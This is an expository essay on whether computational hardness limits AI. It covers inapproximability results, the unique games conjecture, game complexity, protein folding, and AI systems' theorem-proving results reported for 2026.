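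The guarantee depends on geometry. If travel costs can be any numbers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed ratio unless P = NP. Suppose such an algorithm always found a tour within 1,000 times the cheapest. Take any network of n towns, and let travel cost 1 between linked towns and 1,000n + 1 between all others. If some round trip visits every town exactly once using only links, the cheapest tour costs n, and the algorithm must return one costing at most 1,000n. If there is no such trip, every tour costs more than that. The cost of the algorithm's tour would therefore show whether such a trip exists, which is an NP-complete question.

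### Proofs that a reader can check in a few places

This last example supports Walsh's reply that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to find approximate answers to some problems. Walsh gives no theorem, but theorists have proved many that he could have cited, and most of them rely on the 1992 PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem.

Ordinary NP-hardness proofs don't show that approximation is hard. In Cook's translation of a checking program into a formula, one can choose any certificate and work out the value of every gate. This satisfies every clause except perhaps the last, which requires the output to be true. In a formula with a million clauses, one can therefore satisfy 999,999 of them whether or not the answer is yes. A proof that approximation is hard needs formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable.

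The PCP theorem provides this gap. A checker has to read all of an ordinary proof, because a single mistake can invalidate it. Arora, Carsten Lund and colleagues, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra, showed how to rewrite any proof that a formula is satisfiable so that a checker can read just a few bits, chosen at random. The length of the new proof is polynomial in the length of the formula. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, it rejects any supposed proof at least half the time. The number of bits it reads does not depend on the size of the formula. Roughly speaking, the new format works like an error-correcting code and spreads every mistake over much of the proof.

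We can treat each bit of the unknown proof as a variable, and each of the checker's polynomially many possible random choices as a constraint on a few variables. If the original formula is satisfiable, some proof meets every constraint; otherwise, no proof meets more than half of them. An algorithm that always met at least 60% of the largest possible number of constraints could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. Rewriting each constraint as a fixed number of clauses gives a smaller gap for 3-SAT itself. In 1994, Bart Selman used results of this type to show that, unless P = NP, Blocksworld has no approximation scheme, so the factor of two can't be brought arbitrarily close to one.

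### Thresholds for 3-SAT, Clique and games

If each variable in a 3-SAT formula is set by a coin toss, a clause with three different variables fails in only one case out of eight, so on average 7/8 of the clauses hold. In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than the 7/8 that coin-tossing achieves on average, even on satisfiable formulas.

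Reductions can carry such gaps to other problems. Ni (2026), in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut*, starts from Håstad's theorem about equations that each specify the remainder when the sum of three unknowns is divided by 3. Random values satisfy a third of the equations on average, and it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the equations can hold together from systems in which barely more than a third can. Ni replaces each equation with a small weighted network that, in the right colouring, has more links between different colours when the equation holds. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish networks in which three colours can separate the ends of almost 29/30 of the links, by weight, from networks in which they can do so for barely more than 9/10.

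Clique, the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another, is far harder to approximate. Håstad, and later David Zuckerman under the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP, showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a group within a factor n^(1−ε) of the largest, for any ε above zero. Returning a single point achieves a factor of n. The theorem doesn't establish that this limit holds for networks of a million points, but if it did with ε = 0.1, an algorithm might be unable to distinguish a network whose largest group has 250,000 points from one whose largest group has four.

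Part of the reason is that small gaps in Clique can be amplified. Given a network G, we can build a new network whose points are pairs of points in G. Two different pairs are linked if their first members are equal or linked, and their second members are too. If the largest fully linked group in G has k points, the largest in the new network has k². A gap of a factor of 2 therefore becomes 4, and repeating the construction makes it 16. The new networks are also much larger, so the full theorem needs a more efficient form of the PCP theorem.

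For PSPACE, Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor replaced the written proof with a debate between two players, of which the checker reads only a few bits. In a longer version of Ann and Ben's game, suppose Ann wants as many clauses as possible to be true. The four researchers proved in the 1990s that approximating the number she can guarantee, within some fixed ratio below 1, is PSPACE-hard. General planning is harder still to approximate, because even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-hard. Unless P = PSPACE, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a plan within any ratio of the shortest.

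### What the unique games theorem settles

For some problems, the best guarantee and the best NP-hardness proof remained far apart for decades. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture to close such gaps. A unique game has variables with a fixed number of possible values, and constraints such as "x minus y leaves remainder 3 after division by 7". In each constraint, the value of one variable determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold together, finding a solution is easy, because one can try each value for one variable and work out the rest. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when nearly all the constraints, but not all, can hold together.

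OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with a Lean-checked version. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) states the result exactly: for any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a fixed set of values and a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games. The reduction maps satisfiable formulas to games in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold at once, and unsatisfiable formulas to games in which at most a fraction δ can. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the release also included direct proofs for the main applications that do not use unique games.

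One of these is Max-Cut, which asks how to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that first gives each point an arrow in a space of many dimensions, so that the arrows of linked points are as far apart as possible overall. It then cuts the space in two with a random plane through the centre. If two arrows are at an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, whereas the first stage gives their link a score of (1 − cos θ)/2. The total score is at least the size of the best cut, so the ratio is at least

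min over θ of (θ/π) / ((1 − cos θ)/2) ≈ 0.878.

The ratio of the probability to the score is smallest at about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845. This minimum, about 0.878, is the Goemans–Williamson constant. As the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records, it is now a theorem that achieving any higher ratio is NP-hard. Håstad's methods had shown this only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941.

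The other is Vertex Cover, which asks for the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every link. A simple method picks any link with neither end in the set, adds both ends, and repeats. The links it picks share no points, and every cover must include an end of each, so the result is at most twice the minimum. The same release contains a proof that guaranteeing any ratio below two is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, a method that takes a few minutes to teach therefore has essentially the best guarantee possible for an efficient method. P ≠ NP is still unproven, and *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) points out that none of the new results brings P versus NP closer to a solution.

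### How far the reply succeeds

Walsh is right that giving up exactness doesn't remove every obstacle. Unless P = NP, no agent that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate, however intelligent, can guarantee a good approximation to Clique. But these are worst-case results. On an ordinary map, for example, no five countries all border one another, so a program can solve Clique exactly by checking every group of up to four. SAT solvers satisfy every clause of many industrial formulas, not just 7/8 of them.

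Thresholds can also move when the inputs are slightly restricted. In *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) study networks in which no point has more than d links. Their algorithm starts like Goemans and Williamson's, but nudges each point towards one side or the other according to its neighbours. It beats the 0.878 ratio by at least a constant times 1/(d log d). They also prove that the gain can't be much larger in the worst case, so the threshold for these networks is a little above the general one.

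Inapproximability theorems are asymptotic too. A reduction with a large gap can turn a modest formula into a huge network, so the theorem doesn't establish that networks of any useful size are hard. Some of these theorems also assume more than P ≠ NP. For example, a paper by Pasin Manurangsi on finding dense groups of points in a network originally assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A day after OpenAI announced the refutation, Manurangsi posted a version that assumes "Almost-ETH" instead.

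Even a correct approximation ratio may be a poor measure of success. If a set of points touches every link in a network, the points left over have no links between them. Finding the smallest such set is Vertex Cover, and finding the largest collection of unlinked points is Clique with links and gaps exchanged. Suppose a network has 1,000 points and its smallest cover has 500. A cover with all 1,000 points is within a factor of two of the smallest, but it leaves no points over, when 500 unlinked points were possible. Depending on its goal, an agent may care about the size of the cover, the number of points left over, or neither.

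### Satisficing and the cost of falling short

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, thought that people rarely look for the best option. In the 1950s he proposed that they set a level of aspiration and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for instance, decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. In Simon's account, the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't.

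Accepting a good-enough option can shorten a search enormously. If each option independently has a 1% chance of being good enough, a satisficer examines a hundred on average, whether there are a thousand options or a billion. Finding the best one without any shortcut means examining them all. But how much the search shortens depends on where the agent sets the level, and it doesn't shorten at all if the agent accepts only the optimum. In a 3-SAT formula, satisfying 7/8 of the clauses is easy, but guaranteeing any fixed fraction above that is NP-hard.

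Sometimes an agent can't settle for an approximate answer. A decryption key with one wrong bit is usually worthless. In 1994 Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a lookup table of about a thousand entries was missing five, and Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the consequences. In kidney exchange, patients whose donors are incompatible swap donors in small cycles, and a plan that falls 1% short can leave someone without a transplant. David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2007 that finding the best plan is NP-hard when cycles may have at most three pairs. They also wrote a program that found exact optima for simulated pools of 10,000 pairs, so a task that requires an exact answer can still be solvable at a useful size.

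Defenders of the argument from hardness might cite cases like these to show that approximate answers aren't enough. But these cases also make it harder to defend premise 4, that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards. If the last 1% is worth a great deal, whether in transplants or in a close contest, an agent may gain a great deal by securing it on slightly larger problems than its rivals can.

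## The formal problem and the task an agent faces

An agent may need an exact answer on a large input and still not face the problem that a hardness theorem covers. People usually support Premise 1 of the argument about intelligence, that the tasks that matter are instances of hard problems, by showing that a task can be translated into a logical formula, a planning problem or a game. Such translations are easy to find, but many of them go in the wrong direction to prove that the task is hard.

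### Sorting as a logic puzzle

Sorting numbers is easy for a computer, but one can also write it as a satisfiability problem. The formula has a variable for each pairing of a number with a place in the sorted list, such as "17 goes in third place". Its clauses require every number to have a place, forbid two numbers from sharing one, and forbid a larger number from coming before a smaller one, so any satisfying assignment gives a sorted list. Merge sort can sort a thousand different numbers with about 10,000 comparisons, but the formula for the same task has a million variables and about 250 billion clauses, and someone who saw only the formula might think the task hopeless.

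Translating sorting or map colouring into satisfiability (SAT) shows only that these tasks are no harder than SAT. It is a mistake to read such a translation as proof that a task is hard. That proof requires a translation in the other direction, from every instance of a known hard problem into the task. Every problem in P can be translated into 3-SAT by a program that solves the problem itself, then writes a satisfiable formula if the answer is yes and an unsatisfiable one if it is no. Even telling odd numbers from even ones can therefore be written as SAT.

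The same mistake is harder to spot when the hardness result applies to a whole language. The first step of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists inference in Bayesian networks among the hard tasks. These networks are diagrams that record which events make others more or less likely. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) traces this to what the networks can express, since any language that can state every 3-SAT formula can encode NP-hard problems. But inference in a doctor's network of a few diseases and their symptoms isn't hard just because another network could encode a hard formula.

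*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), which treats some moral dilemmas as inference problems of this kind, points out that the difficulty depends on the network's structure. If only one path joins any two events, a program can compute exact probabilities by passing numbers along each link once in each direction.

Even a reduction in the right direction establishes hardness only for the general problem. Aaronson gives the example of asking whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. People find this question very hard for large numbers in general but very easy for numbers that end in 0, and 432,150 belongs to both families. He thinks the difficulty depends on whether the agent knows a fast method for some family that contains the question and notices that the question belongs to it. A hardness proof is therefore relevant to an agent's task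 only if the agent could encounter the inputs that the reduction produces.

### Deciding whether and finding how

Theorists mostly prove hardness for yes-or-no questions, whereas agents want plans, routes and moves. Hardness carries over from the question to the search. If an agent could always find a solution within a known time whenever one existed, it could answer the yes-or-no question by waiting until the time ran out and checking whatever it had found. For the same reason, knowing in advance that a solution exists doesn't by itself make the worst case easier. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) uses the link between question and search to justify modelling people's reasoning about one another's beliefs as a decision problem.

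Conversely, a yes-or-no question can be easy even when the related search is hard. A polynomial-time algorithm discovered in 2002 determines whether a number is composite without finding any of its factors. No published algorithm for ordinary computers factors every large number in polynomial time.

The board game Hex is a cleaner case. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Draws are impossible, and an extra stone never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second, placing another stone at random whenever the strategy's next space was already taken. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. The argument works on a board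 of any size, but it doesn't produce the strategy, and nobody knows one for large boards, as Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) note in *Checkers Is Solved*.

Counting solutions is yet another problem. Broersma and colleagues give the example of asking how many tours of a set of cities are shorter than a given length. Theorists expect counting solutions to be harder in general than deciding whether one exists, but few travellers need the count.

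### Board games of any size

Theorems about growth don't apply to an ordinary chessboard, which has a fixed size, so theorists study chess on n × n boards, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. The input is a position, and the question is whether the player to move can force a win. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) reviews results on how hard this question is, which depends on how the rules keep a game from going on forever. The table also uses the class EXPSPACE, which contains the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

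| Game on an n × n board | Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | No such limit | No position may occur twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Chess | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go | not a usual rule | EXPTIME-complete (Japanese rules) | open (Chinese rules) |

Othello and Hex are PSPACE-complete, like Ann and Ben's game. Every move fills a space, so the games are short and a program can search them with little memory. A game with no limit on its length can last for exponentially many moves. If the rules forbid repeating a position, the legal moves depend on all the earlier positions, and a program may have to remember exponentially many of them.

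In Go, the Japanese rules forbid only the immediate recapture of a single stone, so longer cycles are possible. The Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position. The question of whether Go is EXPSPACE-complete under the Chinese rules has been open for more than forty years. Bläser and Czerner prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete if the input also includes a small circuit that recognises which positions have already occurred.

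No polynomial-time program can decide every position in chess without a draw rule on boards of every size. This does not depend on a conjecture, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ. Even a hardness result this firm has not kept machines from outplaying people. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016.

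The theorem is consistent with those matches. It concerns who wins if neither side makes a mistake, whereas a champion only has to beat opponents who do. The proof also uses strange positions. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved the result for chess, wrote that players "would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions" from a reasonable start.

The complexity class of chess also depends on the fifty-move rule, which lets tournament players claim a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move. A generalised form of this rule changes generalised chess from EXPTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete, but abolishing the rule in ordinary chess would prolong a few endgames and leave most games unchanged.

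In a Go ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group while the other keeps extending it, usually in a zigzag across the board. Deciding whether the group escapes is PSPACE-complete when the board can be arbitrarily large. On the ordinary 19 × 19 board, beginners learn to tell whether it escapes by following the diagonal with their eyes until it meets a stone or the edge.

### Solved games and superhuman programs

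A game is weakly solved when someone knows the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. Checkers and Othello are hard in their generalised forms, but researchers have weakly solved both on the usual 8 × 8 board.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forwards from the start until every line they needed reached one of those positions. The proof took about 10^14 steps of search and showed that perfect play leads to a draw. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that perfect play in Othello also leads to a draw, based on a search of 1.5 × 10^18 positions, about one in every seven billion in the game.

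These searches could skip so much because they used alpha-beta search. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies to that move. In the best case this halves the exponent, so a search that would have visited 10^20 positions visits about 10^10.

Programs played checkers and Othello better than any person long before either game was solved. Schaeffer's checkers program, Chinook, was much stronger than any person by 1996, eleven years before checkers was solved. The Othello program Logistello beat the human world champion in 1997, 26 years before Othello was solved. Chess remains unsolved. Takizawa thinks it might be next, though perhaps only after a theoretical breakthrough. According to dev.ua's *Elon Musk argued with Chess.com about AI's ability to completely "solve chess"*, Musk maintained in September 2026 that a superintelligence would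 find a way to compress the positions mathematically. The theorems about n × n boards can't settle whether he is right.

A superhuman program can still be far from perfect. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays better than any person on the positions that normally come up, but worse than an amateur on some that don't. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained programs to exploit it. One won 91% of its games against a network from December 2023 by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Another won 56% against a stronger network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search for each move. This second attack makes KataGo form a ring of stones and then overlook the danger to it. Amateurs easily learn to see this danger, so computational hardness doesn't explain these losses.

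*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that chess and Go refute Myhrvold, who named them among AI's greatest successes, because they are hard in the way he thought would put problems out of reach. This needs a slight correction. The hard problem is solving the games, and no program has solved either one. They count against Myhrvold's argument because a program can win without solving them.

Aaronson makes a more careful case for the relevance of the n × n theorem. He grants that perfect chess on the ordinary board would take a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60. But he thinks the theorem still helps to explain why someone can know the rules without knowing the best move, because experience shows that asymptotic results rarely mislead. That seems right, but it applies equally to people and programs, so it doesn't help to explain why programs beat people.

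### Protein folding

In an essay quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Ramez Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain can't find its shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 shapes. Yet many proteins fold within minutes, as *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* explains. The paper credits Christian Anfinsen with the usual hypothesis, that the final shape is the one with the lowest free energy.

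The hardness theorems concern a much simpler model. Each link is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a square grid, with each link at a different grid point. Every pair of H links that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain lowers the energy by one. Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the smallest interesting case, the chain HPPH, which has energy 0 when straight and −1 when bent into a square, because its two ends become neighbours. The decision problem is whether a given chain has any fold with energy below a given number.

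In *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998), Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. They started from a problem already known to be NP-complete, whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once, and turned each network into a chain. The H links of that chain tend to crowd together into a large square with some flaws, and the hard part is to line up the flaws as well as possible. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved a similar theorem for three dimensions in the same year.

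These proofs are sound, but they are far removed from biology. The chains they use encode networks and did not evolve in any organism. *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?* (2013) points out that the proof for the flat model also allows more shapes than prediction programs usually consider, and that those programs in turn allow more than are biologically possible. The length of the chains matters too. *Constraint Logic Programming approach to protein structure prediction* acknowledges the NP-completeness results but says that solving chains of 200 to 300 links would already be an important contribution. An earlier hardness proof, *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, states that it is about algorithms and doesn't address how molecules behave.

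Real proteins fold fast even though the general problem is hard. One possible explanation is that evolution discarded the chains that didn't fold. LaBean, Butt and colleagues (2011), in *Protein Folding Absent Selection*, tested this by making proteins with random sequences of 71 amino acids, and found that compact shapes with some regular structure were common among them. But a protein can be compact without having one precise fold, so selection may still explain a good deal. Another possible explanation is that some chains settle into a shape that is easy to reach but not quite the lowest in energy. In that case, predicting the real shape and minimising the energy are different problems.

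AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network that predicts a protein's shape using what it learned from the known structures of well over 100,000 proteins, rather than searching for the lowest-energy fold. Its 2020 version takes the protein's sequence together with related sequences from other organisms. If two links touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so the related sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. In a blind test that year, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

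AlphaFold's success in predicting how proteins fold is not evidence about whether P equals NP. To bear on that question, a program would have to find the best fold for every chain, including those that encode networks, and AlphaFold has never done that. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* misreads this success when it suggests that machine-learned predictions might indicate that P equals NP, though it then concludes that real folding is more likely not an NP-complete problem.

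AlphaFold also leaves much of the biology open. *Challenges and limitations in computational prediction of protein misfolding in neurodegenerative diseases* distinguishes predicting the final structure from explaining how the chain gets there and what forces drive it. AlphaFold addresses only the first. The 2020 version is much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It predicts a single static shape, although some proteins switch between shapes and others have long stretches with no fixed shape, and it often misses the effect of a single mutation that makes a protein unstable. A later version also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and small molecules, but it still predicts only structures, not the folding process. None of these gaps looks like a consequence of NP-hardness, and several come from a shortage of data.

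### How an agent can change its problem

The related sequences are extra information, which can turn one problem into another. Aaronson gives jigsaw puzzles as an example of an NP-complete problem. If the manufacturer numbers the backs of the pieces, assembling the puzzle becomes a sorting problem.

New tools can have a similar effect. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a self-driving car, which can measure distances directly with a laser scanner, while a human driver has to judge them by eye. But when Broersma and colleagues examined claims that exotic computers could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, they found that every claim relied on some physically impossible resource. For instance, machines that compute with continuous quantities would need exponentially growing precision.

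An agent can also change its surroundings. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at recognising where it is, so the owner paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor, and the robot only has to read them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* connects this with John von Neumann's remark, as paraphrased by Freeman Dyson, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

An agent can do some of the work before it faces a problem. During a game, a checkers program can look up any position with ten pieces or fewer in the 237 gigabytes of files that Schaeffer and colleagues computed. In the formal version of this, a program gets a hint, called an advice string, that it doesn't have to compute. The hint may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. An exponentially long hint can be a table of all the answers for inputs of that length, but, as Broersma and colleagues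 point out, somebody still has to compute the table.

The simplest way to make a hard problem easier is often to change the goal. Blocksworld planning, for example, becomes easier when the plan doesn't have to use the fewest moves. Protein designers go further and choose their own instances, because they need only one chain that works and can ignore the hard ones. They pick a shape, look for a chain that should fold into it, and discard any candidate whose shape they can't predict with confidence. In 2003 David Baker's group used this approach to make Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature.

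### Problems that stay hard

One good reply from defenders of the argument is that some agents cannot swap their problem for an easier one. A doctor may need to know the effect of the particular mutation a patient carries. A codebreaker with a single intercepted message may have no access to the sender's computer or to anyone who knows the key. A chess player is not allowed to rearrange the board. In such cases the formal problem may describe the task fairly, and the argument then depends on how hard and how large the actual inputs are, and on how good the answer has to be.

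The other reply is that an agent that looks for an easier version of its problem may only move the difficulty elsewhere. In Aaronson's thought experiment about using a waterfall to play chess, one could in principle encode a position in the water at the top and read off a good move at the bottom. But any program that worked out the right encoding would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself, so the waterfall would contribute nothing. Aaronson also credits Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for some task might exist but take exponential resources to find.

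A theorem supports this second reply. If P ≠ NP, no efficient agent can turn every 3-SAT formula into an easy problem with the same answer, because converting the formula and then solving the easy problem would be a fast method for 3-SAT. Like other worst-case results, this leaves open how often an agent will succeed with the formulas it meets.

Moving the difficulty into preparation can also save a lot of work when the results are reused. Laboratories spent decades determining the structures that AlphaFold learned from, and training the network took a lot of computing, but DeepMind has since used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A program can use the checkers files in any number of games. Preparing for a problem that will never come up again saves no work, unless the problem resembles others closely enough for the same preparation to help.

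Sometimes no one has to solve the hard problem. For example, a jigsaw manufacturer can number the pieces without solving the puzzle, because the picture was whole before it was cut up.

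## Theorem proving as a test of the argument

In theorem proving, the formal problem and the real task are unusually close. A mathematician who wonders whether a statement is true wants a proof, and a program can check a formal proof line by line. The oldest version of the argument that hardness limits machine intelligence is about this task. AI systems proved enough theorems in 2026 that we can now compare the argument with results.

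### Rabin's argument of 1974

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms. Smaller parts of mathematics, such as Presburger arithmetic, looked more promising. Sentences in Presburger arithmetic can use whole numbers, addition, "for every" and "there exists". For example, "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1" means that every number is even or odd. Mojżesz Presburger found a method that decides all such sentences, and programmers tried it on computers in the 1950s. Dean and Naibo recount that it was impractical even for very simple sentences.

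Fischer and Rabin proved unconditionally that every other method also takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of n symbols, where c is a constant. If c were one tenth, every ten extra symbols would square that number.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence*, Rabin suggested that the poor performance of theorem-proving programs was therefore inherent. He wrote that for rather short sentences, the shortest proof or decision would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impractically long. He offered this as a possibility, and it goes well beyond the theorem, which guarantees only one hard sentence at each large enough length.

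### How a short sentence can be so hard

Presburger's language has no symbol for multiplication, but Fischer and Rabin found short formulas that describe multiplication up to an enormous limit. Suppose a formula M already describes x × y for every x below some limit N. Any number below N² equals a × b + c + d for some a, b, c and d below N. With N = 10, for example, 99 = 9 × 9 + 9 + 9. Multiplying such a number by y then takes only multiplications by numbers below N, because

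(a × b + c + d) × y = a × (b × y) + c × y + d × y.

With a × b itself, that makes five multiplications. Copying out M for each would make the formula about five times as long every time the limit was squared. Fischer and Rabin instead wrote M once, after the words "for all p, q and r, if p, q and r are the numbers in any of these five multiplications". The formula then grows by only a fixed amount each time. Starting from N = 2, squaring the limit k times raises it to 2^(2^k).

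Another technique, based on remainders, lets a short sentence refer to the digits of even larger numbers, and those digits can record a computer's run step by step. A sentence whose length is proportional to k can describe a run of about 2^(2^k) steps. A fast method for deciding all such sentences could find the outcome of these runs in much less time than the runs themselves take, and the diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem rules that out.

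The bound also holds for nondeterministic machines, which can guess, so it limits proofs as well as programs. If every true sentence had a short proof, a machine could guess the proof and check it faster than the bound allows. So for some true sentences, even the shortest proof is doubly exponential in the length of the sentence. This holds for any choice of axioms that a program can recognise quickly. The argument from hardness is strongest here, because insight doesn't help when a proof is too long to write down.

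But Presburger arithmetic is an odd place to look for the limits of mathematics. It lacks full multiplication, so it can't define prime numbers or express the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. And many of the sentences people want to decide in it are easy. In 1991 William Pugh published a program called the Omega test, which decides Presburger sentences about whether two passes through a loop in a computer program use the same piece of memory. It is very slow in the worst case, but on sentences from real programs it was fast enough for a compiler to use.

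### Gödel's letter about proofs of limited length

Mathematicians mostly want proofs that somebody could write down. In March 1956 Kurt Gödel put a question about such proofs to John von Neumann, who was dying of cancer. Let ψ(F, n) be the number of steps a machine needs to decide whether the formula F has a proof of length n, and let

φ(n) = max over F of ψ(F, n).

Gödel asked how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, thinking further about the problem would make no sense. No reply from von Neumann is known.

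Gödel asked about a problem that is now known to be NP-complete. Given a statement and a number n, the problem is to decide whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The number is written as n marks so that it counts towards the size of the input. The problem is in NP because the proof is the certificate. It is NP-hard because any 3-SAT formula can be turned into the statement "this formula has a satisfying assignment". If the statement is true, it can be proved by writing down a satisfying assignment and checking each clause. The length of this proof is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the formula, and n is set to that bound. If the statement is false, it has no proof of any length, provided the axioms are sound. A fast method for Gödel's problem would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

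On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, including P versus NP. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would collect all seven million, because the resulting fast algorithm would find the other six proofs.

If P ≠ NP, nobody can build a machine of the kind Gödel described. But φ(n) is a maximum over all formulas, so a machine could still find most of the proofs that mathematicians look for.

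### The argument as it stood in 2024

Dean and Naibo updated Rabin's argument. They argue that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that the complexity of deciding which statements are provable accurately measures how difficult that goal is. No algorithm solves this decision problem for the usual axioms, and the problem is intractable for many weaker theories. They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty, and that settling open questions will stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people.

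The two philosophers acknowledged that the weak point is that mathematicians work on particular statements, and these "naturally occurring open questions" might be easier or harder than arbitrary ones. They also wrote that it would be highly relevant if automated methods had already settled a longstanding open question, but that they knew of no high-profile case.

Dean and Naibo did discuss some lesser open questions that had been settled by computer. In 2016, for example, researchers used a SAT solver to prove that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red or blue, three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². Dean and Naibo regarded such successes as refined brute-force search, applied to statements that a finite search can confirm if they are true. They listed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, both Millennium Prize Problems, among the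 more substantial open questions.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. A fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 working at once, finished the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. The whole effort, which included other problems, used 300 billion. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that that many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model.

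A month later, most proofs took far less computing. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after its model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing used per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most results came from one prompt to a single agent.

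*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. It reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Four days after the release, when it was written, 42% of the results had complete proofs in Lean, and 14 had needed repairs. OpenAI had also withdrawn three manuscripts within a day, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a mistake of this kind can't get through it.

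Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and most of the rest are proofs of general statements, so the results don't fit the description of AI's earlier successes as brute-force search for a finite object. One of these proofs came close to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros in question have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had never proved a fixed upper bound below 1 on those real parts, and the October proof excluded every real part above 7/8.

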